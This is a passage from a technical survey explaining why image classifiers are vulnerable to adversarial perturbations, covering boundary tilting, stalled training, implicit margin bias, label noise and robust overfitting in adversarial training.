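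Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and moving the same distance again produces a genuine image of the other class.

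Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that linearity alone does not explain the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs. These are invisible and look like noise, whereas those that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the average three minus the average seven. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the boundary must also lie close to the data.

### Adversarial strength as an angle

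They measure closeness by comparison with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average (centroid) is nearer. Its boundary cuts the line between the two centroids in half at a right angle. The mirror image of an input is the point equally far away on the other side of the classifier's boundary. The adversarial strength for a class is

$$\arctan\left(\frac{\text{distance from the mirror image of its centroid to the other centroid}}{\text{distance from the mirror image of its centroid to its own centroid}}\right).$$

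Strength is zero when the mirror image of one centroid lands exactly on the other. It approaches a right angle when the mirror image is very close to the original centroid, because a tiny change then moves an average member of the class across the boundary.

If the boundary passes midway between the centroids, this expression reduces to a single angle. Put the origin at the midpoint, so that the centroids are $-au$ and $au$, where $u$ is a vector of length one. Let $\phi$ be the angle between $u$ and the classifier's weight vector. Rescaled to length one, the weight vector is $n = \cos\phi\,u + \sin\phi\,v$, with $v$ perpendicular to $u$. The centroid $-au$ lies at distance $a\cos\phi$ from the boundary, so its mirror image is

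$$-au + 2a\cos\phi\,n = a(\cos 2\phi\,u + \sin 2\phi\,v).$$

This point is $2a\cos\phi$ from the original centroid and $2a\sin\phi$ from the other one. The second distance divided by the first is $\tan\phi$, so the adversarial strength is $\phi$. If the boundary passes closer to one centroid, that class has the stronger adversarial examples.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) gives a simpler version. With two classes of equal size, the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting distances for misclassified images as negative, is $a\cos\phi$. Here $a$ is half the distance between the class centroids, and $\phi$ is the angle between the boundary and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. If the centroids are 10 apart, the average falls from 5 for the nearest-centroid classifier to 0.78 when $\phi$ is 81°.

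### Tilting along a low-variance direction

A boundary can tilt by a large angle and still have a low error rate. Suppose the data follow a bell curve in two directions, with variance 1 in the main direction and $10^{-6}$ in the other. A boundary through the centre starts perpendicular to the main direction, then tilts so that its weight vector turns towards the low-variance direction. The table shows the share of points that change label relative to the untilted boundary, and the distance to the boundary from a point one unit along the main direction.

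| Tilt, as a share of a right angle | Labels changed | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.03% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.016 |

Tilting from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels, but an attacker then needs a perturbation less than a sixth as long. To see why so few labels change, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the flat cloud of points into a round one. This also changes the tilt from $\phi$ to $\phi'$, where

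$$\tan\phi' = \sqrt{\frac{\text{low variance}}{\text{main variance}}}\;\tan\phi .$$

With a variance ratio of $10^{-6}$, the square root is 0.001, so a tilt of 81° becomes 0.36° and a tilt of 9° becomes 0.009°. In a round cloud, the points that change sides lie in the two wedges between the old and new boundaries. Their share is the angle between the boundaries divided by 180°, here 0.35/180, or 0.2%. If the variance is exactly zero, tilting the boundary by less than 90° changes no labels.

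Classifier B in the earlier two-class picture is classifier A tilted by 72°. This tilt makes B more vulnerable than A, even when the discs are flat and both classifiers label every ordinary input correctly.

### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin classify adversarial examples by how tilting the decision boundary affects the error rate. They compare against the linear classifier with the lowest possible error rate or, if there are several, the least tilted of them.

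| Type | Tilt of the classifier | What the tilt gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the nearest-centroid classifier) | – |
| 1 | Up to that of the most accurate linear classifier | Lower error |
| 2 | Greater than that | Nothing |

Overfitting explains only type 2. The other types arise because a flat boundary cannot capture the real difference between the classes.

Training tilts the boundary too far when the extra tilt lets the model fit noisy examples. How far it tilts depends on regularisation, as Tanay and Griffin explained in 2018. The SVM's hinge loss on an example is $\max(0, 1-\|w\|t)$, where $t$ is the example's signed distance from the boundary. Strong regularisation keeps the weights so small that every example lies on the sloping part of the loss. The average loss is then $1-\|w\|\bar{t}$, where $\bar{t}$ is the average distance, so training makes that distance as large as possible,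 which brings the tilt to zero. With weak regularisation, the weights grow until almost all of the loss comes from misclassified examples, and training tilts the boundary as far as necessary to classify those few correctly.

### Experiments with regularisation

To test this, Tanay and Griffin returned to the images with a black or white right half and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, but kept their labels. Any classifier gets about half of the noise images wrong, so the lowest possible error is 2.5%. They compared a soft-margin SVM, which can leave some training examples on the wrong side of the boundary, with a hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training example correctly.

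| Classifier | Training error | Tilt, as a share of a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| Soft margin | 2.2% | 0.032 |
| Hard margin | 0% | 0.97 |

The formula for the average distance puts an image about 34 units from the soft-margin boundary but only 1.6 from the hard-margin one. A move of 1.6 units spread evenly over 10,000 pixels changes each pixel by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hard-margin perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, as GoogLeNet's do, even though the classifier was linear.

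The hard-margin classifier has clearly overfitted, since its fit to the noise images does not carry over to new ones. But the tilt probably barely reduces accuracy on ordinary test images, because they lie about 1.7 units from the tilted boundary and the noise in their left halves typically shifts them by less than 0.3. The experiment therefore shows that fitting noise can cause vulnerability, but not that test error rises with vulnerability.

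The MNIST experiment provides better evidence of that. Tanay and Griffin separated threes from sevens at seven levels of regularisation, each ten times weaker than the one before. As regularisation weakened, the tilt rose from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. Test error was lowest at the middle level, where the tilt was roughly half a right angle. At the three weaker levels, training error approached zero, test error rose and the boundary moved closer to the data, as would be expected if overfitting and vulnerability had a common cause. At the three stronger levels, however, further regularisation continued to reduce vulnerability but increased test error.

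At the regularisation level with the lowest test error, the weight on each group of directions was roughly proportional to the spread of the data along those directions. With weaker regularisation, low-variance directions began to dominate the weights. The boundary never tilted along directions in which the training images did not vary at all, because these cannot separate a noisy example from the rest.

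In 2018, Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of digits, with 81 levels of regularisation for each pair. Weak regularisation again gave the lowest training error, and strong regularisation gave the largest average distance between the data and the boundary. Test error was lowest at a level in between. Whether the boundary's tilt became extreme depended on how hard the two digits were to separate.

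### Low test error with extreme vulnerability

Tanay and Griffin also report a case that does not fit a simple link between adversarial vulnerability and overfitting. Before training, they rescaled the MNIST images in one of two standard ways. Pixel normalisation gives every pixel the same variance, and whitening also removes the correlations between pixels. For each method, they chose the regularisation that performed best.

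| Preparation | Test error | Tilt, as a share of a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| Whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than those trained on the original pixels but more vulnerable than any of them. After whitening, a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ was enough to change the label. Even random noise could change it, although the classifier performed very well on unmodified digits.

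This happens because whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, a weight of 1 on the whitened direction acts like a weight of 1,000 on the original pixels, but the penalty is still computed from a weight of 1. In the most extreme directions, the variance was only rounding error. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would prevent this. More generally, a penalty limits vulnerability only if it measures distance in the same way as the attacker.

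Vulnerability can also arise in directions that play no part in overfitting. When a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent, every update is a combination of training inputs, so a pixel that is black (zero) in every training image keeps its random starting weight. An attacker can exploit this weight by changing the pixel, but the weight has no effect on ordinary test images, where the pixel is also black. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved that such unused dimensions make two-layer networks more vulnerable without affecting how well they generalise.

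Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of type 2 tilting. Their only evidence was that the perturbations looked alike, and they did not know how to regularise a deep network to prevent the tilt. Later researchers tested the hypothesis directly. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training prevents the tilt, which would explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the data manifold.

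### Stalled training

Rozsa and colleagues blame the training process for leaving the boundary too close to the data. With the logistic loss, an example pushes on the boundary with strength $1/(1+e^m)$, the size of the loss's slope, where $m$ is the score margin.

| Score margin | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Suppose that in a batch of 64 examples, 63 have a margin of 5 and one has a margin of −2. The misclassified example contributes about twice as much to the gradient as the other 63 combined. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes, and the boundary moves little further from an example once that example is correctly classified. Such an example may have a large score margin and still lie very close to the boundary. Rozsa and colleagues call this evolutionary stalling. They argue that it also harms generalisation,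 because the network never forms a broad, flat region around each training point.

Their remedy, Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG), amplifies the weak gradients. At each layer, let $g_i$ be the length of the gradient for example $i$ and $g_{\max}$ the largest such length in the batch. BANG multiplies the example's contribution to the weight update by

$$\left(\frac{g_{\max}}{g_i}\right)^{\tau\,(1-g_i/g_{\max})},$$

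where $\tau$ sets how evenly the examples count. The largest gradient stays the same, and the smallest ones grow the most. With $\tau = 0.8$, close to the values used on MNIST, the slope of 0.007 in the example becomes 0.32. The 63 correctly classified examples then push about 23 times as hard as the misclassified one.

### What rescaling the gradients achieved

Rozsa and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and the hot/cold method. The hot/cold method does not use the gradient of the loss, and here it targeted the most similar wrong class. Both attacks could change pixels as far as the valid range allowed, so a successful change could be visible. The table shows two ordinary networks and six BANG networks for each dataset.

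| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, BANG | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, BANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.2% | 99.1–99.3% | 79.6% | 79.2–80.4% |
| Fast gradient success | 90–91% | 1.5–4.5% | 97% | 34–46% |
| Hot/cold success | Over 99% | 94–99% | 99% | 96–98% |
| Largest pixel change, hot/cold (out of 255) | 122–123 | 147–204 | 18–22 | 48–77 |

The fall in fast gradient success is mostly an artefact. Nearly all the failed attacks on MNIST, and most of those on CIFAR-10, failed because the gradient of the loss was exactly zero and gave no direction to follow. In single precision, a probability rounds to 1 once the score margin is above about 17, and the gradient then vanishes. BANG makes this more likely because it raises the scores of examples that are already correct. Like the networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied, the BANG networks had learned to resist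 one attack while others still worked.

The hot/cold results are better evidence of a real improvement. That attack still nearly always succeeded against BANG networks, but on CIFAR-10 it had to change the most affected pixel two to four times as much as it did for ordinary networks. BANG networks also resisted random noise better. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 100 out of 255 changed the label of about 20% of the copies for an ordinary network and 3% for a BANG network. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 40 changed the label of 46.0% and 39.1%, respectively. Rozsa and colleagues did not test a strong multi-step attack.

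The effect on generalisation counts against a simple common cause. If stalling caused both adversarial vulnerability and overfitting, restarting the stalled examples should reduce both. But in preliminary experiments, BANG tended to make the MNIST network overfit more, and the network became very confident even when it was wrong. Rozsa and colleagues therefore added dropout to all their networks, including the ordinary ones. The best BANG accuracy on MNIST was then 0.16 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. That is a difference of only 16 images, and they had tried 169 combinations of settings.

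They also found that applying BANG to a network that had already finished ordinary training gave far less robustness than using it from the start. This is hard to explain by stalling alone, because if the boundary had merely stopped too early, we would expect BANG to start it moving again.

### Gradient descent keeps widening the margin

Work on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, suggests that training never stalls completely. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers without a bias term, on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. It proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the separating boundary whose nearest training point is as far away as possible, which is the hard-margin SVM solution.

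Once every example is correct, all the gradients are small, but some are much smaller than others. The slope of the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so an example with margin 5 pushes about 150 times as hard as one with margin 10. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine how it moves. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \text{a remainder that is usually bounded},$$

where $\hat w$ is the hard-margin solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this late phase as a slow rotation of the boundary while the weights grow.

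The rotation is extremely slow. The shortfall from the best possible margin shrinks as $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that, with a fixed step size, no loss in a large family gives a faster rate than the logistic loss. Evolutionary stalling therefore reasonably describes training runs of practical length, even though the boundary never stops moving.

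Continued training can also improve generalisation. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between the 50th pass and the last, its error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although most of the improvement came before the training error reached zero. The validation loss more than doubled over the same period, because the growing weights increased the confidence of the network's remaining wrong predictions.

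In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Networks of rectified linear units without bias terms have this property. The normalised margin of such a network is its smallest score margin divided by the same power of the weights' length. Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough.

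They also trained an MNIST network for up to 10,000 passes, raising the learning rate as the loss fell so that training did not slow down.

| Passes through the data | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The network became noticeably more robust to L2 perturbations, though the last 9,000 passes added little. Test accuracy did not improve. Stalled training may therefore explain part of the network's vulnerability, but not its test errors.

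Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that a nonlinear network can be just as slow. Their network has two rectified linear units and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line, so the best boundary is at 0. The actual boundary is at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where $w_1, w_2$ are the weights and $b_1, b_2$ the biases of the two units. Training brings the numerator to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. If the numerator is 1, as large as or smaller than in a tenth of their successful runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the centre takes around $10^{43}$ steps. But a boundary at 0.01 or even 0.1 is still far from both points, so this slowness alone would not make the network vulnerable to small perturbations.

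### When the widest margin is still vulnerable

The hard-margin solution can also put the boundary too close to the data. In the task with 5% noise images, it had a tilt of 0.97. Maximising the smallest distance made the average distance tiny, because the boundary had to fit the noise images as well. For such data, the two accounts have opposite implications for long training, which moves the boundary away from the nearest points but may also increase the tilt.

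Even without noise, an ordinary bias term can put the boundary too close to the data. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight, so it minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$ instead of $\|w\|^2$. Suppose two training points, (9, 1) and (11, 1), have different labels. The best boundary is vertical and lies at a distance of 1 from each point, but its bias is −10, which makes $\|w\|^2+b^2$ equal to 101. Gradient descent instead converges to weights (1, −5) and a bias of −5, which reduces the sum to 51. This boundary is only 0.2 from each point. It is tilted 79° from vertical because it depends on the second coordinate, which is the same for both points and so carries no information about the label.

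In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) proved a general bound of this kind for data that lie in a lower-dimensional flat region away from the origin. They also found that the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network used very few of its dimensions. As a remedy, they proposed training on differences between examples of opposite classes, which cancels any coordinate that has the same value in every example.

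In nonlinear networks, gradient descent widens a margin measured relative to the size of the weights, and this margin can differ greatly from distance in input space. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They constructed a network that classifies every training point correctly and misclassifies one only after a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. But if training reaches zero loss, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to a network that is much less robust. With about as many examples as dimensions, a single perturbation, added or subtracted, makes that network misclassify every training point, and its length does not grow with $d$. The proof requires that the number of examples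 be at most roughly the number of dimensions, though in experiments the perturbation also worked on much larger training sets.

### Slow learning along low-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) combine the two accounts in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. In their example, a classifier distinguishes birds from insects by wing length and by whether the animal has a beak. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. To separate the two groups completely, the classifier also needs the beak feature, which varies little.

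Gradient descent learns wing length much faster than the beak feature. The loss curves more sharply along directions of high variance, which limits the step size in all directions. If the beak feature has a tenth of the spread of wing length, it has about a hundredth of the curvature and takes roughly 100 times as many steps to learn. Until then, the classifier relies too heavily on wing length, and its boundary passes close to some of the animals.

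Tanay and Griffin's classifiers were vulnerable because they put too much weight on low-variance directions that helped them fit noise, whereas the classifier in the bird example is vulnerable because it puts too little weight on a low-variance direction that carries real information. Strong regularisation helps in the first case but could make the second worse, since it also limits the weight on the beak.

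The experiments of Haldar, Xing and colleagues support the explanation based on slow learning. Longer training made networks much more robust without any adversarial examples, and so did second-order methods, which adjust the step to the curvature in each direction. Batch normalisation reduced these gains. In a small example with overlapping classes like the birds and insects, training and test accuracy were both 100% from the 100th pass onwards, but the boundary kept moving away from the data.

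## Memorised labels and overfitting during adversarial training

Wrong labels can also cause a decision boundary to lie too close to the data. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A network that fits this label must classify at least a tiny region around the photograph as "dog", and the edge of that region passes close to any nearby photographs of cats. The effect on test error can be negligible, because few new images fall inside the region. Researchers call overfitting benign when a network fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new data well.

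Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that such a network can be extremely vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduces this vulnerability, but it has its own form of overfitting, in which the network keeps becoming more robust on training images but less robust on test images.

### How wrong labels create adversarial examples

Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain at least a share $c_1$ of the data. Each ball has a probability of at least $c_2/N$, and all the points in a ball belong to one class. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. Sanyal and colleagues proved that if the number of training examples is at least

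$$m = \frac{N}{\eta\,c_2}\log\frac{N}{\delta} ,$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker with radius $2\rho$ can cause errors on at least a share $c_1$ of new inputs. This holds for any classifier that fits all the training labels, whatever its structure.

The proof is a union bound over the balls. A random training example lands in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/N$, so the chance that none of the $m$ examples does so is at most $e^{-\eta c_2m/N}$, which equals $\delta/N$ for the $m$ above. Over all $N$ balls these chances sum to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every ball contains a mislabelled training example. The classifier reproduces that wrong label. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so the attacker can move every other point in the ball onto the mislabelled one.

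For example, if 100 balls hold 90% of the data in equal shares, then $c_1 = c_2 = 0.9$. With 1% label noise and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives $(100/0.009)\times\log 2000$, or about 84,500 examples. About 845 of these have wrong labels, with about 7.6 in each ball. An attacker can then cause an error on at least 90% of new inputs. Yet a classifier that errs only at the mislabelled points has a test error of zero, because a new input almost never matches one of them exactly. Collecting more data does not help if the share of wrong labels stays the same, since each ball then contains more of them.

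The premise is hard to satisfy for images. An L-infinity attack with the usual radius of 8/255 requires balls of radius 4/255. Even if the data filled only a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it would take about $10^{15}$ such balls to cover it, and each would need its own mislabelled example. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, also cite a measurement that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than 0.2 apart, while 8/255 is only about 0.03. If a mislabelled cat is also that far from the correctly labelled cats, no attack of the usual size can turn one into the other. Wrong labels can then cause vulnerability only if the network assigns the wrong class to a region extending well beyond the mislabelled image.

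### Experiments with label noise

To test the effect of wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues built a simple task from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one image or the other, flipped some labels, and trained a four-layer network to fit them. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of projected gradient descent at a radius of 64/255.

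When the Gaussian noise was weak, the examples of each class were nearly identical. The network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its error under attack stayed low. When the Gaussian noise had a variance of 1, the network fitted every label. Over a range of label noise rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply.

The theorem does not strictly cover this result. With a variance of 1, two noisy copies of the same image differ by more than 64/255 in about 86% of their pixels, so the attacker could not have moved a test image onto a mislabelled one. The network probably fitted the wrong labels by responding to patterns in the noise, which made it sensitive to small changes that resemble those patterns. The mislabelled examples were still involved, since most successful adversarial examples lay close, in the network's last hidden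 layer, to training examples with the same true class and the same wrong label.

By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and it was much less vulnerable than at iteration 160, when it had fitted both. Longer training therefore narrowed the margin here, although it widens the margin when all the labels are correct.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to part of the full MNIST training set. As that part grew, the error under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

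### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Adversarially trained networks fit fewer wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues inspected every training image that such networks misclassified. Some, in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, were mislabelled, and ordinarily trained networks had fitted those wrong labels. Because they inspected only misclassified images, their results do not show how many wrong labels the adversarially trained networks did fit.

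In a controlled experiment, Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. Ordinary training fitted all of them. A network trained adversarially with a radius of 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, and 994 of these had random labels, so it fitted almost every correct label. But 15% of the training set is 9,000 images, and about 8,100 of them would have received a wrong label. The adversarially trained network therefore fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels too. This agrees with the geometric argument that a flexible classifier can enclose a mislabelled point in its own region if the gap around that point is wide enough.

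Leaving rare but genuine examples unfitted, such as pictures of an unusual breed of cat, can cause errors on similar test images, as with the small island in the geometric theory. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical images, one in the training set and one in the test set, that looked unlike the rest of their class. Models trained normally classified both images correctly, while adversarially trained models got both wrong.

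They also used self-influence, which is how much a network's chance of classifying an example correctly depends on having seen that example in training. Rare examples have high self-influence. On CIFAR-10, the training images that only the robust network misclassified had higher self-influence than is typical for their class.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 reached 99.98% accuracy on training images and 95.3% on test images. Adversarial training with an L2 radius of 1 lowered these to 86.0% and 81.6%. Both fell by about 14 points, so the extra test errors came from fitting the training set less closely, not from overfitting.

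### Simple boundaries and vulnerability

Removing every wrong label would not make ordinary networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with discs in the plane. One class's discs are centred at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and each disc of the other class lies one unit to the right of one of these. If the discs have a radius of 0.346, a diagonal line separates the classes but passes within 0.008 of every disc. A staircase-shaped boundary also separates them and stays about 0.154 away, roughly 20 times as far. Both classifiers have zero test error, so ordinary data gives no reason to prefer the staircase.

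Networks in their experiments tended to draw boundaries that were too simple to be robust, but more detailed labels helped. CIFAR-100 sorts images into 100 classes, which form 20 broader groups. A network trained on the 100 classes, with its outputs then summed within each group, was less vulnerable to adversarial attack than one trained only on the groups.

The choice of classifier can also determine whether training can fit wrong labels at all. In another of their examples, the inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the class depends on the number's binary digits. A classifier that rounds its input to the nearest whole number has to give each interval a single label, so it cannot fit the wrong labels. The best such classifier makes no errors on new inputs, even under attack at any radius below 1/4. A more flexible classifier can fit the wrong labels by giving every mislabelled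 point its own tiny interval. It can still have zero test error, but once the training set is large enough, an attacker with even a very small radius can cause errors on at least 10% of inputs.

According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Hao and Zhang showed in 2024 that fitting noisy targets exactly also makes regression models steeper and therefore easier to attack. They proved this for linear regression and for a simplified model of wide neural networks. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their targets differ by 1 only because of noise, a function that fits both must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere between them. Its average error can remain small, but an attacker can exploit the steepest places.

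### Robustness needs more data

Adversarial training removes some of this steepness around the training images, but much of the improvement does not carry over to new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained networks against L-infinity attacks. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified almost all training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on training images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the overfitting appeared only under attack.

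Schmidt and colleagues explain the gap with the model of two Gaussian classes that Uesato and colleagues later used for pseudo-labels. The class means, $\theta$ and $-\theta$, have length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. Averaging $n$ training inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a weight vector $w$ equal to $\theta$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate.

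On a new input, the score margin averages about $d$. Errors in the individual weights mostly cancel in the score, so they do little harm to clean accuracy. But an L-infinity attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and in this norm the errors add up. When they dominate the weights,

$$\epsilon\|w\|_1 \approx 0.8\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sigma d}{\sqrt n} .$$

This stays below $d$ only if $n$ exceeds $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. The table gives an example with $d = 10{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.25$, noise with a standard deviation of 5, and each coordinate of $\theta$ equal to 1 or −1.

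| Training examples | Average margin | Standard deviation of margin | Reduction under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,170 | Over 99.9% | About 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,380 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

One example is enough for almost perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker then defeats the classifier about half the time. At a fixed radius, robustness requires about ten times as many examples when inputs have 100 times as many dimensions, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can achieve robustness with far fewer examples. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any classifier's robust accuracy is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

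This limit does not apply to MNIST because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate, so a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to 1 or −1 removes the perturbation and needs no extra data. Adding this step to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness. No such step is available for colour photographs, which is one reason researchers turned to unlabelled images for more data.

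### Why a regulariser can overfit

Adversarial training overfits, even though it is a regulariser, because it penalises the worst case only within $\epsilon$ of each training input. Training can reduce this penalty by changing the function in those regions and nowhere else. Weight decay, by contrast, restricts the function everywhere because it depends on the weights alone.

If the training points form a grid with a spacing of 1 and the L-infinity radius is 0.1, the protected regions around the points cover 20% of a line, 4% of a plane and about one ten-millionth of a ten-dimensional space. A flexible network can keep its prediction constant in every protected region and still put the decision boundary right next to most new inputs. Whether it does depends on how it interpolates between the training points, which the penalty does not control. VAT has the same weakness, although unlabelled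 data let it protect many more points.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps reducing the robust loss on training images but raises it on test images. This effect, called robust overfitting, occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both L-infinity and L2 attacks. It differs from the catastrophic overfitting described earlier, in which a network learns to defeat a single-step attack on both training and test images.

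The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the network from the point in training where it did best. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an L2 radius of 128/255, this lowered the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues also found that with early stopping, standard adversarial training was about as robust as nearly all the newer methods of the time. Some of the published advantage of those methods may therefore be due to when training stopped.

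None of the other remedies they tried, including weight penalties and data augmentation, did significantly better on its own than early stopping. Double descent, a pattern in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow, did occur in adversarially trained networks, but it did not explain the overfitting.

To see which test images lose their robustness, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the network at its most robust with the network at the end of training. The final network no longer resisted attacks on 10.2% of the test images that the earlier one had classified correctly under attack, and it gained robustness on only 3.3%. It still classified more than 95% of the newly vulnerable images correctly without an attack, so robust overfitting had moved the decision boundary closer to these images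 but rarely past them.

### The role of hard examples

One explanation is that the decline begins when the network starts to memorise training images that it cannot learn to classify robustly in any general way. To identify such images, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of the same architecture with six robust training methods and attacked each one at its most robust point. They called a training image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack. At a radius of 8/255, 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were unlearnable for ResNet-18, and the number depended strongly on the radius.

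| Perturbation radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable images for ResNet-18 | 38 | 642 | 2,518 | 5,217 | 7,865 |

The number was also smaller for larger networks, falling at 8/255 from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. Most of these images therefore cannot simply be mislabelled, since a larger network or a weaker attack makes them learnable.

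Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 again. It reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on these images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. But shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images made the network much less robust on test images. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness, and the network fitted these images by memorising them.

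This test alone does not prove that the unlearnable images cause the decline, because it never removes them. Lee and Chung came closer by building training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell further late in training when the share of unlearnable images was larger.

#### A model of the mechanism

Lee and Chung also proved that a few such images can be enough in a simplified model. Each input consists of several patches, one with a signal that indicates the class and the others with random noise. The network can represent the signal in all but a few inputs.

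The network first learns the signal it can represent. The loss on inputs with that signal then becomes flat, so they stop influencing training, much as confidently classified examples do with the logistic loss. The remaining inputs still have a high loss, so they keep changing the weights. Since the network cannot represent their signal, it fits their noise patches. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new input and override its signal. The robust test error tends to zero when there are no unlearnable inputs, but a few of them raise it to at least about one half, even on new inputs whose signal the network has learned.

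The proof's assumptions may make this outcome easier to reach than it is in practice. The attack can change only the patch with the signal during training, but it can change every patch at test time. Training therefore never penalises sensitivity to the memorised noise, whereas ordinary adversarial training would.

### Pruning and softening hard examples

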